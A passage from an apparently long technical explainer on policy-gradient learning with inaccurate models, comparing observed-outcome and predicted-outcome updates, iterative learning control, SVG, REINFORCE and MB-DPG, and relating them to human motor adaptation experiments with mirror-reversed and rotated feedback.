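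| Â | Gradient at θ = −1.2, predicted path | Gradient at θ = −1.2, observed path | Where θ settles, predicted path | Where θ settles, observed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | +0.032 | +0.032 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1.1 | +0.004 | +0.024 | −1.10 | −1.05 |
| 1.3 | −0.004 | +0.008 | −1.30 | −1.15 |
| 1.5 | −0.108 | −0.008 | −1.50 | −1.25 |

The last two columns assume small steps of fixed relative size and a model that never improves. In the reaching task, the observed-outcome update stopped only when the hand was on the target. Here it can also stop before the final state reaches zero, at θ = −(1 + Â)/2, because the wrong model gives ds₂/dθ = 0 there. Even so, the real final state is a quarter as far from zero as with predicted-path updates. With Â = 1.5 both methods make the policy worse than at the start, but the reward falls from −0.0016 to about −0.004 with observed-path updates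 and to about −0.06 with predicted-path updates.

### When an approximate gradient is good enough

An inaccurate gradient estimate can still be useful, because a small enough step along it raises the reward whenever the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is less than 90 degrees. With a single parameter, as in the example, this means that the estimate has the right sign.

The convergence theorem of Abbeel and colleagues builds on this fact. It assumes that the system is deterministic or nearly so, the dynamics and rewards are smooth and bounded, and the model's derivatives with respect to state and action are everywhere within ε of the true ones. The gradient computed along the real path is then within Kε of the true gradient, where K depends on the number of dimensions, the size of the rewards and the length of the task. As long as the true gradient is longer than Kε, the angle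 between it and the estimate is less than 90 degrees.

The theorem also assumes an exact line search, in which the agent finds the best policy along each estimated direction before computing a new direction. Under these conditions, learning converges to a region where the true gradient has length at most √2·Kε. This region surrounds a local optimum, so a better policy may exist elsewhere. Near the optimum the true gradient is short, so the model's error can make the estimated gradient point in any direction. *Iterative Learning Control* reports that in practice the policy tends to oscillate there.

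The condition concerns only derivatives, so it allows a constant offset of any size. Abbeel and colleagues use such an offset as a counterexample to purely model-based control. Suppose the real system follows s′ = s + a, the model is s′ = s + a + c, and the reward is −s′². As in the reaching task, the agent misses by the offset. It therefore earns −c², which can be arbitrarily bad even though every derivative of the model is exact. With the correction, the agent measures c in one real trial.

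The assumption of a nearly deterministic system matters because the correction relies on the whole gap between prediction and observation recurring. If a gust of wind caused the gap, the gap will be different in the next trial. Abbeel and colleagues also tested the method in a flight simulator and on a radio-controlled car. The texture of a carpet pulled the car off its planned path.

### Iterative learning control against planning

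Engineers call this family of methods iterative learning control. A machine repeats the same task and uses the recorded errors to correct its commands for the next attempt. *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* (Vemula, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with planning in a wrong model. The comparison uses linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, and the cost is quadratic in both. An agent can solve this problem exactly for any given model, so the planner's failures come only from errors in the model.

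The one-step version shows where the model enters. The next state is Ax + Bu for a state x and a command u, and the cost is Ru² + Q(Ax + Bu)², where R sets the price of effort and Q the price of missing zero. The commands are

- optimal: u = −BQAx/(R + BQB)
- planning in the model: u = −B̂QÂx/(R + B̂QB̂)
- iterative learning control, once it has converged: u = −B̂QAx/(R + B̂QB)

Planning replaces every A and B with the model's values. Iterative learning control keeps the real A and B wherever the formula describes what the system does, and uses B̂ only as the sensitivity. An error in Â therefore has no effect on iterative learning control. If effort is not penalized (R = 0), B̂ cancels too, which is why the observed-outcome update could reach the target exactly in the reaching task. If effort is penalized, a wrong B̂ distorts the balance between effort and accuracy.

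Iterative learning control does not always cost less than planning. If A, B, Q, R and x all equal 1, the lowest possible cost is 0.5. With Â = 2 and a correct B̂, planning costs 1 and iterative learning control costs 0.5. But with B̂ = 2 and a correct Â, planning costs 0.52 and iterative learning control costs 0.56.

The theorems of Vemula and colleagues concern the worst case over many steps. When the errors are small, the two methods have the same bound up to a constant factor. For larger errors, planning's bound contains extra terms in the squares of the errors. If the model is wrong only at the first step, by ε_A in A and ε_B in B, the bounds on the excess cost are proportional to

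- (ε_A + ε_B)² for iterative learning control
- (ε_A + ε_A² + ε_B + ε_B²)² for planning

Planning's expression is 1.2 times as large when both errors are 0.1 and nine times as large when both are 2. When the model is wrong at every step, the errors accumulate backwards from the end of the task. In strongly damped systems, where each state has little influence on the next, this accumulation disappears for iterative learning control but not for planning.

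The guarantee for iterative learning control also requires the eigenvalues of BR⁻¹B̂ᵀ to have non-negative real parts. With one state and one command, this means that B and B̂ must not have opposite signs, the same condition as on wŵ for a single reach. Without this requirement, the method may not converge to a local minimum.

Vemula and colleagues also simulated two nonlinear systems. For a pendulum whose model had the wrong mass, both methods did well while the mass error was below 0.07. Beyond that, the planner's excess cost rose quickly to about 57, while iterative learning control stayed nearly optimal up to an error of 0.15 and then also deteriorated badly. For a quadrotor whose model omitted wind, the planner's cost rose steeply as the wind grew stronger, but the cost under iterative learning control did not.

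*A Regret Minimization Approach to Iterative Learning Control* (Agarwal, Hazan and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds regret, the gap between the agent's performance and that of the best plan in hindsight. The average regret of its algorithm goes to zero for linear systems that change over time. Vemula and colleagues note that this analysis does not show how performance depends on the size of the model error.

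### Stochastic value gradients and random disturbances

The original stochastic value gradients of Heess and colleagues extend the use of real trajectories to systems with random disturbances. They write the next state as a function of the state, the action and a noise variable ξ. After a real trial, the agent infers the noise that would make its model reproduce the observed transition. If the noise simply adds to the prediction, this is

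ξ = s′ − f̂(s, a)

which is the same quantity as the correction of Abbeel and colleagues. The agent treats it as one random draw, though, and averages its gradients over many trials.

Heess and colleagues' SVG(∞) carries the gradient backwards through the entire recorded trajectory. They tested it on a simulated hand that pulls a ball by a spring, with random forces on the ball and a reward only after 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily. An otherwise identical method that computed gradients along model-generated trajectories made little progress, because prediction errors accumulated over the long rollout. REINFORCE also did very poorly, so on this task the agent needed both a model's derivatives and real states.

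Real states do not stop errors in the derivatives from accumulating. SVG(∞) multiplies many of the model's Jacobians together, and Heess and colleagues warn that their errors can compound during backpropagation just as prediction errors do in planning. Their alternative, SVG(1), uses the model's derivative for one step and a critic for everything after it:

dJ/dθ ≈ [dr/da + γ(dV/ds′)(df̂/da)](da/dθ)

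Here V(s′) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from the next state, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. Using a simulated three-link swimmer, Heess and colleagues shrank the forward model's network from 20 hidden units per state variable to 10 and then 5. SVG(∞) performed dramatically worse with the smaller networks, while SVG(1) did as well as before.

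Shrinking the critic on a cart-pole task reduced the performance of SVG(1) less than that of a method related to DDPG that had no forward model. Splitting the work between a critic and a model thus limits how much errors in either one reduce performance.

Later work gave the name SVG a different meaning. In *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning*, Amos, Stanton and colleagues (2020) use SVG(H) for any method that starts from a recorded state, runs the model forward for H steps, adds a critic's estimate at the end and differentiates the total. When H is at least one, such a method takes both the states and the derivatives from the model, so it is a predicted-outcome update. Garibbo and colleagues' label fits this later convention. Evidence that "SVG" fails under model error may therefore not apply to the original method.

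### How errors compound over a rollout

When an agent feeds a model's predictions back into it, the error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose that each prediction is off by at most e and that the system, under its policy, stretches the difference between two states by a factor L at every step. After H steps, the predicted state can be off by

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With L = 0.8, this never exceeds 5e. With L = 1.2, it is about 26e after 10 steps and about 45,000e after 50.

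*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) studies agents that learn by differentiating through models of one another. The models' error never exceeded 0.012 at any point on a test grid. But when the agents stopped updating their models after an initial exploration phase, the payoff per interaction over about 50 interactions was about 1.0 higher in the model than in reality. This gap was present before any policy update, and the paper attributes it to small errors compounding through the agents' reputations. When the agents kept updating their models, the gap was only 0.1 to 0.3.

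Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound for agents that learn both the dynamics and the reward function and train entirely on simulated rollouts. For any fixed policy, the difference between its total reward in the model and on the real system is at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The model's largest one-step errors are ε_rew in the reward and ε_dyn in the next state. L_f, L_r and L_π are the largest factors by which the dynamics, the reward function and the policy can magnify a difference in their inputs. Errors in the reward only add up over time, whereas the system can amplify errors in the state. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than one, so it does not cover systems that amplify errors strongly. It held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues checked. It was almost exact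 in a few, but about 65 times too large in the median case.

**The case for short rollouts.** Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO, bound how much of an improvement in the model can be lost on the real system. Their measure of model error, ε_m, is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the model and the system assign to the same event. A second quantity, ε_π, measures in the same way how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If no reward exceeds r_max, the real total reward falls short of the predicted one by at most

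2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)

The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter to the agent, which is about 1/(1 − γ). For an unchanged policy with r_max = 1 and a model error of 1%, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.8 out of a maximum total reward of 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it allows a shortfall of 198 out of a maximum of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

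Janner and colleagues therefore analyse branched rollouts, which start from states that the agent has really visited and follow the model for only k steps. Their first bound for this scheme is smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. That bound takes a very pessimistic view of how fast the model gets worse as the policy changes. When they measured this, they found that models trained on more data coped better with new policies. If the agent knows the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, the shortfall is at most

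2r_max[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ)]

after combining two terms of their formula. The first term falls with k, because a longer rollout reflects more of what the new policy does. The second term rises with k as model errors add up. One more step lowers the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 11 steps for a model error of 0.09 and about 69 steps for an error of 0.05. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the best length is still zero.

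The bound is too loose to set k in practice, but experiments also favour short rollouts. Amos and colleagues varied H on simulated walking and swimming tasks. On a four-legged "ant", the mean final reward was 4,473 with two model steps and 1,389 with ten. On a one-legged hopper, it fell from 2,852 to −2,511, while on an easy swimming task it hardly changed. Longer rollouts also make the gradient noisier, so prediction error may not be the only cause of these drops. Amos and colleagues also found that using the model to train the critic can do more harm than using it to improve the policy, even when the rollouts are short.

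These bounds all limit the gap between predicted and real reward. They don't directly measure the error in the gradient, which can be wrong even when that gap is small. Gammelli and colleagues point to a related mismatch in training, in which the agent fits its model to minimise prediction error although its objective is to maximise reward.

### What model-free gradients cost

REINFORCE on the real system accumulates no model error, but in long tasks its updates can vary so much that learning needs an enormous number of trials.

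Tu and Recht (2018) calculated this cost for a family of linear-quadratic problems in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. One agent fits a linear model to N rollouts and computes the best controller for it. The other uses REINFORCE for N rollouts. The system has n state variables and d commands, and each rollout lasts T steps. The table gives the excess cost for large N, without constant factors, and its ratio to the model-based agent's excess cost for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 50.

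| Method | Excess cost | Ratio in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | At most nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE, effectively no baseline | At least T²dn³/N | 250,000 |
| REINFORCE, baseline equal to the expected future cost from each state | At least Tdn²/N | 500 |
| REINFORCE, using the exact advantage of each action | At least d²n/N | 5 |

The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Tu and Recht gave REINFORCE the exact baselines and advantages, which a real agent would have to estimate. They also proved that no method of this general kind can beat the model-based rate on these problems by more than a constant factor.

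As in Recht's quadrotor problem, the true system is linear, so the fitted model becomes exact as data accumulate. With a misspecified model, the excess cost would stop falling at some level b. If REINFORCE's excess cost after N trials is C/N, REINFORCE does better once N exceeds about C/b. It therefore overtakes a badly wrong model early, but overtaking a slightly wrong one can take more trials than a robot could make.

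High variance can also leave an agent with an unsafe controller. For the quadrotor problem in *A Model, You Know What I Mean?*, Recht checked whether controllers trained on ten-step rollouts would keep the system stable indefinitely. The controller from the fitted model did so after one rollout. The share of policy gradient runs that produced a stable controller never exceeded 90%, even after thousands of rollouts.

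**When exact derivatives are worse.** Differentiating through a model can give a noisier policy gradient than REINFORCE does. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared REINFORCE with gradients computed by differentiating a simulator's equations. Both methods used the same simulator, so model error did not affect the comparison.

Their simplest example is a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when θ + w is at least zero, where w is random noise. The derivative of this reward is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an agent that averages derivatives always gets zero, even if it evaluates them on a real path. But raising θ increases the chance of getting the reward. At θ = 0, with noise of standard deviation 1, the gradient of the expected reward is about 0.4. REINFORCE can estimate this gradient because it compares rewards on the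 two sides of the jump. In robotics, collisions and sliding contacts produce such jumps.

Many simulators replace the jump with a short, steep slope. The derivatives then have the right average, but only because a few samples are huge. Suppose an estimate is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise. Its average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time, and the agent can't detect the problem from the spread of the samples because there is none. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

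Stiff or chaotic systems cause a different problem, because multiplying many large derivatives makes the simulator gradient extremely noisy. REINFORCE's variance grows with the length of the task and the number of commands but does not depend on the size of the derivatives. In a simulated 200-step pushing task, simulator gradients learned better when the contact was soft, and REINFORCE learned better when it was a hundred times stiffer. Suh and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two estimates that relies on REINFORCE wherever they disagree too much.

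In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) re-examined this advice. They confirmed that empirical bias occurs in the small test problems, but on standard simulated robots they got strong results by weighting the two estimates at each time step by their variance, without any test for jumps. They concluded that noise is usually the bigger obstacle in practice.

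Onoda and colleagues also state that "unbiased" in their analysis refers to the reward in the simulator, not in the real world. REINFORCE is no longer protected from model error if the agent runs it on simulated rollouts, because it then estimates the gradient of the wrong objective. Timor and colleagues prove that random errors in a learned reward average out over many rollouts, but a systematic error that varies with the policy's parameters biases the gradient however many rollouts are averaged.

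*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) contains a similar result for GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares several attempts at the same task. The attempts come from AI research agents, and a learned model scores them without running them. The bound on the final shortfall has one term that shrinks with training, one that shrinks with the step size, and one proportional to the square of the model's bias. More training or smaller steps leave the bias term unchanged, so only a better model or real results can reduce it.

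## Reaching experiments with disturbed feedback, in simulation and in people

The theory for a single reach predicts that an observed-outcome update will still work despite a constant offset in the model, but will fail when the sensitivity changes sign. Garibbo and colleagues simulated both cases, mainly to find out whether deep reinforcement learning resembles the way people learn to move. When people see a reach land to the left of the target, they shift the next one to the right, which neuroscientists call error-based learning. If a mirror reverses what they see, the same correction makes their reaches worse. Garibbo and colleagues found that REINFORCE, DDPG and a predicted-outcome method didn't make this mistake, so they designed MB-DPG to make it.

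### How MB-DPG works

MB-DPG is an observed-outcome update with exploration and a replay buffer added. Like the other three algorithms, it drew each command from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean equal to the policy's output for the current target. The predicted-outcome method used the same kind of forward model and buffer, so it differed from MB-DPG only in where it evaluated the error. The policy and the forward model were linear functions for the simplest tasks and neural networks for the simulated arm.

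### Mirror reversal of a one-dimensional reach

In the first experiment the outcome was y = wa + c, and c equaled the target position, so a command of zero hit the target. Once an algorithm had brought its error below 0.1, Garibbo and colleagues flipped the sign of w. The flip didn't change the distance between hand and target for any command, so any later change in performance had to come from learning.

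REINFORCE, DDPG and the predicted-outcome method kept improving without interruption when the feedback was mirrored. The predicted-outcome method did so even while training its model on mirrored outcomes, as the theory predicts for a mirror line through the target. MB-DPG got worse immediately, and it recovered and converged only after its model had learned a negative sensitivity.

MB-DPG was therefore the least robust of the four in this experiment. But the mirror line ran through the target, so the other methods did not have to find a new best command. Garibbo and colleagues placed the line there to match an experiment with people, and they note that the method does not require this position. The result shows which algorithms use the observed direction of the miss, but it is little evidence of how well any of them would cope with a reversal that moved the best command.

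### A 30-degree rotation

The second experiment disturbed the feedback less severely, using a visuomotor rotation. The experimenter turns the cursor's path by a fixed angle around the starting point, so a reach straight ahead appears to go off to one side. Garibbo and colleagues represented this by adding a constant θ to the outcome, y = wa + c + θ, with θ equal to 30 degrees (about 0.53 radians).

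MB-DPG began to correct its reaches immediately and had largely recovered while its forward model was still far from the new value of θ. People also recover from a 30-degree rotation within a few trials, according to data that Garibbo and colleagues took from an experiment published in 2000.

In this one-dimensional version, a rotation is a constant offset, so it does not change the sensitivity. On a real table, it also turns every correction by 30 degrees. That is well within the 90-degree limit for small corrections, but the simulation did not test this effect. The simulation also included only MB-DPG. The theory suggests that a predicted-outcome method would have adapted only after its model had learned θ.

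### Learning to reach with a simulated arm

For the third experiment, Garibbo and colleagues used a more realistic arm, with a shoulder and an elbow, that moves in a horizontal plane. It has the proportions of a person 1.80 metres tall who weighs 80 kilograms. Each reach starts from the same posture and lasts 0.4 seconds, divided into 100 steps. Before the arm moves, the policy chooses one number per joint for every step, 200 in all, and it can't correct them during the reach. Each number controls how the torque at its joint changes. The reward depends on how far the fingertip ends up from the target, with a penalty for arriving at speed.

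The task was to learn to reach either a single target or 50 targets with one policy. Both model-based methods learned better than REINFORCE and DDPG, and the gap was much larger with 50 targets. The two model-based methods performed about equally well, as expected when the arm never changes and the model can become very accurate.

The forward model has two advantages here that don't depend on which update the agent uses. Each reach gives it four numbers to learn from (two joint angles and two joint velocities), while a critic gets a single reward. The arm's mechanics are also the same for every target, so a reach to one target improves the model for the other 49. REINFORCE has neither advantage, and the noise in its updates grows with the number of commands.

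The comparison with DDPG is less reliable than the one with REINFORCE. Garibbo and colleagues tuned each algorithm on five random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and tested it on ten new ones. DDPG's best settings worked well on the tuning seeds but broke down on the new ones. Its poor result therefore reflects instability, and a more stable variant might have done better.

The tuning was also coarse. Garibbo and colleagues tried seven evenly spaced learning rates for each algorithm. For REINFORCE, the rates ranged from 0.000005 to 0.001, so the second-lowest was about 34 times the lowest, and the best rate could have fallen between them. For the other algorithms, the second-lowest rate was about 17 times the lowest. The large advantage with 50 targets probably does not depend on the coarse tuning, but its exact size might.

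### A constant error in the arm's model

The fourth experiment is the direct test of a mis-specified model. While training the forward model on the 50-target task, Garibbo and colleagues added an offset to the outcomes it learned from. They drew the offset once per run from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and kept it fixed throughout the run.

If the offset of 0.25 radians applies to a joint angle, it is about 14 degrees. With the hand 50 centimetres from the shoulder, an error of that size in the shoulder angle alone would shift the predicted hand position by about 12 centimetres.

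At the lowest level, both methods did about as well as without an offset. At the two higher levels, the predicted-outcome method did much worse, while MB-DPG stayed close to its original performance.

This result agrees with the theory, but it was an easy test for MB-DPG. A neural network can reproduce a constant offset by changing only the biases in its last layer, which doesn't affect the derivatives that MB-DPG uses.

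Garibbo and colleagues motivate the experiment with tiredness and injury, which would also change the sensitivity, but they never gave the simulated arm a model with wrong sensitivities or changed the arm during learning. Their claim that MB-DPG should converge as long as the sensitivity has the correct sign comes from reasoning about one dimension, whereas with 200 commands and four outcomes the sensitivity has no single sign.

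The test also left out REINFORCE and DDPG. The offset could not have affected either of them, so their results from the third experiment would still hold. Garibbo and colleagues did not establish how large the offset must be before REINFORCE would outperform a method that uses predicted outcomes.

The experiments also don't test how MB-DPG handles errors that build up over a sequence of states, because every reach is a single decision. The arm moves through 100 time steps, but the forward model predicts the final posture directly from all 200 commands and never takes its own predictions as input. Garibbo and colleagues expect difficulty with longer sequences, because derivatives carried back through long stretches of chaotic motion tend to explode. They suggest that people may avoid this by learning over short windows, each covering a single action, but add that nobody knows how a learner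 would divide a long movement into these windows.

### What people do when the feedback is mirrored

The human data behind the mirror-reversal experiment come from *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith, 2021), which reports three experiments with a total of 47 people. The experiments were about implicit adaptation, the part of the correction that people make without intending to. This can differ from deliberate corrections, such as aiming to the left of a target.

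Neuroscientists had mostly explained implicit adaptation by a forward model. On this view, when the brain's predictions are wrong, it updates the model and then uses it to choose the next command. Hadjiosif and colleagues tested an alternative called direct policy learning, in which the error changes the commands themselves, without going through a prediction. Under a rotation, both mechanisms shift the hand the same way, so decades of rotation experiments could not distinguish them. In an earlier version of the study, *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020) point out that the two mechanisms should have opposite effects under a mirror reversal.

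Suppose the target lies on the mirror line and the hand drifts 2 degrees to the right. The cursor then appears 2 degrees to the left.

- Under direct policy learning, the person sees a leftward miss and corrects to the right. The hand moves further from the target, the cursor moves further to the left, and the next correction is larger.
- Under forward-model-based learning, the person gradually learns that rightward commands send the cursor to the left. The command predicted to hit the target is still the one straight ahead, so the errors should not keep growing.

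Hadjiosif and colleagues found that implicit adaptation made the errors larger. Its development over time and its differences between targets also fitted direct policy learning but not forward-model-based learning. They accept that there is good evidence that people use forward models to keep track of the body's position, and dispute only that people use them to plan the next reach.

The inference depends on how a forward model would generalize, because a model that shifts its predictions but keeps its old slope also produces corrections in the wrong direction. The growth of the errors over time and their pattern across targets are therefore stronger evidence than a wrong first correction. Hadjiosif's simulation script, on the page *Tools*, has settings for the width and spacing of the model's basis functions, which determine how far learning from one command spreads to neighbouring commands.

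**How this relates to MB-DPG.** On the face of it, Hadjiosif and colleagues reject forward models as the source of adaptation, while Garibbo and colleagues explain the same data with an algorithm that has one. The disagreement is mostly about names. What Hadjiosif and colleagues call forward-model-based learning chooses commands by their predicted outcomes. Direct policy learning changes the command by a fixed multiple of the observed error:

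change in command = k(y* − y)

An observed-outcome update has the same form, with k = 2ηŵ. The two are identical if the sensitivity ŵ never changes. If it changes slowly, they differ only over long training, when the observed-outcome learner begins to correct in the other direction. The human results are evidence against predicted-outcome updates as an account of implicit adaptation, but a single session can't show whether people have a fixed rule for turning errors into corrections or a learned rule that they revise slowly.

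### The dispute over forward models

Other experiments still support some role for prediction. Bhushan and Shadmehr, in *Evidence for a Forward Dynamics Model in Human Adaptive Motor Control*, compared two ways the brain might adapt to unfamiliar forces on the hand. One adjusts only an inverse model, which turns a desired movement directly into commands, and the other combines an inverse model with a forward model. They interpreted people's reaches as evidence for the combination. This finding concerns how people control a movement and doesn't establish how an error on one reach changes the next.

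Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people "reach" by pushing sideways on a handle that did not move. The cursor followed a fixed path to one side of the target. Participants adapted even though the experimenters told them to ignore the cursor. Szarka and colleagues conclude that a prediction made from the motor command contributes to the error that drives adaptation. This challenges the idea that people simply compare the seen position of the hand with the target. It doesn't settle whether people plan with a forward model, because the result is also compatible with a fixed rule for turning that error into a correction.

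*Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* describes the question as an ongoing debate, and reports that learning in the forward model appears to matter more where researchers have assessed both kinds of learning together. The two sides can also overlap. In some theories the paper mentions, a forward model converts an error in performance into an error in the command, which then trains the controller, as in MB-DPG.

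Feulner, Perich and colleagues trained a simulated neural network to use an error signal to correct its own output during a movement (*A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*). When the same signal also changed the network's connections, the network learned to compensate for repeated disturbances. This shows that a controller can adapt from its feedback corrections alone, but doesn't establish whether the brain works this way.

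A single mechanism may not be enough to explain implicit adaptation. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that it has several components with different goals, which could explain why experiments have reached conflicting conclusions.

### What MB-DPG needed to match the human curves

Plain MB-DPG gets worse after a mirror reversal, as people do, but then recovers completely. People in the experiment by Hadjiosif and colleagues levelled off after getting worse, then improved slightly. Garibbo and colleagues added three features to make the model's learning curve more like the human one.

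The researchers greatly reduced the forward model's learning rate. People have spent their whole lives correcting leftward misses by moving to the right, so they may be slow to learn the opposite. In the adjusted simulation, the model's sensitivity shrank but never became negative.

They limited the effect of large errors by passing the error derivative x through the function β tanh(x/β), which leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps the magnitude below β. With β = 1, a value of 0.1 stays at about 0.1, but a value of 3 becomes 0.995. Other experiments had already shown that people learn proportionally less from very large errors.

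In the human experiment, reaches returned towards normal when the experimenters removed the cursor. Garibbo and colleagues inferred from this that people can feel where their hand is, and added a non-visual signal to the reward by subtracting γa². In this task the command a = 0 hits the target, so the extra term penalizes the hand's true distance from the target, regardless of what the mirror shows.

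They attribute the shape of the resulting curve to a complex interaction of the three. For the one-dimensional task with w = 1, one can work it out by again treating the command as the policy's only parameter. After the reversal, the change in the command is

η[ŵβ tanh(2a/β) − 2γa]

The first term, which comes from the mirrored cursor, pushes the hand away from the target, and the second, which comes from the felt position, pulls it back. Without the second term, the cap would slow runaway growth to steady growth but not stop it. With both terms, the command settles where they cancel, close to a = ŵβ/(2γ) when the error is large enough for the cap to apply. If β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ŵ = 1, the hand levels off at a miss of 1. If slow learning then reduces ŵ to 0.8, the miss falls to 0.8, which produces the slight improvement before the cursor disappears. Once the cursor disappears, only the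 second term remains, and the miss shrinks by a fixed fraction each trial.

With these additions, MB-DPG reproduced the trends in the human data for both the mirror reversal and the rotation. But the three features give the simulation a good deal of freedom. The last one shrinks the command by a fixed fraction on every trial, which is also how models of motor learning usually represent forgetting. The reach data therefore can't show whether a person feels the hand's true position or is losing recent adaptation.

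The same ambiguity appears in the rotation task, where the non-visual term pulls the hand back towards its old direction, which is now wrong. With the values above, a learner facing a 30-degree rotation would never reduce its error below about 3 degrees.

### Several days of practice

If people do revise the sensitivity, longer practice should eventually reverse the correction. Wang and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, looked for this reversal over three days and tried to remove deliberate strategies as far as possible. They analysed data from 13 people who reached for targets all around a starting point. During training, the cursor always went to the mirror image of the target, whatever direction the hand took. The experimenters explained this to participants and told them to ignore the cursor and aim straight for the target.

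The hands drifted anyway, and in the direction that would have made a real mirror error worse. The drift averaged 15.8 degrees at the end of the first day, 13.6 at the end of the second and 10.8 at the end of the third. By then, only one person's hand drifted in the direction that would compensate for a mirror, and only slightly. The average drift decreased between the daily sessions and barely changed within the second or third day.

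The drift did not grow in proportion to the error, which is the angle between a target and its mirror image. It was about 16 degrees for errors of 30 and 60 degrees, and 9.9 degrees for errors of 120 degrees. A cap like the one Garibbo and colleagues used can explain why the drift was about the same at 30 and 60 degrees, but not why it was smaller at 120 degrees, because the capped value never falls as the error rises.

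This experiment is difficult to use as evidence about learned sensitivities. The cursor's direction did not depend on the hand's, so participants could not discover from their own movements that the relation was reversed. A learner that estimated the sensitivity from these trials would get zero, and its corrections would fade without ever changing direction. That is roughly what happened, but other kinds of suppression would produce the same pattern.

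Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, had already trained people with mirrored feedback for five days while separating deliberate aiming from implicit adaptation. According to Wang and Taylor's summary, implicit adaptation went in the wrong direction, peaked at the end of the first day and declined over the next four. The participants could therefore have discovered the new relation, but their implicit adaptation mostly weakened.

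Small reversals don't seem to be any easier. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, compared a 20-degree rotation with a mirror reversal of similar size in 42 people. The targets were 10 degrees to the left and right of the body's midline, so reaching straight to a target produced an initial error of 20 degrees in both groups. Earlier work had shown that people can learn a small rotation implicitly, without being aware of it, but they found no implicit contribution to learning the mirror reversal. The initial errors matched, so their size can't explain the difference.

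### How people master a mirror

People still learn to draw in a mirror, and dentists work with one every day. One explanation is that they solve the problem deliberately. In a second experiment, Wang and Taylor asked 24 people, half with a mirror reversal and half with a 90-degree rotation, to touch the point they were aiming for before each reach. Both groups soon aimed almost exactly where they should.

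With mirrored feedback, the correct aiming point was 99 millimetres from the target. By the end of training, people aimed at 96 millimetres on average, but their hands ended up at 105. Their deliberate aim had solved the task, but implicit adaptation carried the hand about 8 millimetres past the aiming point, which increased the error. A review by Tsay et al. (2024) similarly names conscious strategy as the main source of improvement in mirror drawing in general.

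The same experiment also gave a result that a fixed correction rule doesn't easily explain. Under the rotation, implicit adaptation moved the hand along a circle around the starting point, as it should for a disturbance that changes angles. Under the mirror, which reversed only left and right, it moved the hand only left or right. Implicit adaptation thus reflected the geometry of the disturbance, even though it still went in the wrong direction under the mirror.

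Another explanation is that people build a new controller for the mirrored task and leave the old one largely alone. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* compared ten people who practised with a 90-degree rotation and ten who practised with a mirror reversal about a diagonal line. Both turned sideways hand movements into up-and-down cursor movements and vice versa. In reaches to single targets, the rotation group's error fell steadily to almost zero. The mirror group's error showed no clear learning curve, though the group did better than people who made no attempt to compensate.

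The main evidence that people learn a new controller for a mirror reversal is what happens when the disturbance ends. After a rotation, people keep correcting for it for a while, which suggests that they have altered the controller they normally use. This aftereffect was much weaker after a mirror reversal. In the published reviews of *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, reviewers accept that the two groups differed but question the conclusion, because the aftereffect could also be weak if people had been re-aiming deliberately and simply stopped. Skill with a mirror also tends to improve between sessions while memory for a rotation fades, which is a further sign that the two kinds of learning differ.

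People may also learn the sensitivity. *Learning sensitivity derivative by implicit supervision* (2007) argues that knowledge of sensitivities can't be entirely innate, because nervous systems adapt so flexibly, and describes how a brain could learn them. In a later test, *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, people practised reaching with reversed and rotated feedback, and the target sometimes jumped during the movement. After training, many individual movements showed no wrong-way response to the jump. We would expect this if people had re-estimated the sensitivity, but a new controller would also produce it. The paper also cites medical evidence that patients with facial palsy can learn to control the face and tongue separately after surgeons connect a tongue nerve to the face, and that animals sometimes regain their coordination after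 surgeons swap opposing muscles.

Garibbo and colleagues suggest that people could learn a sensitivity without a complete forward model, by making slightly different movements on successive attempts and noticing how the outcome changes. It seems easier to predict that a harder kick will send a ball further than to predict exactly where it will land.

### When the forward model must learn too

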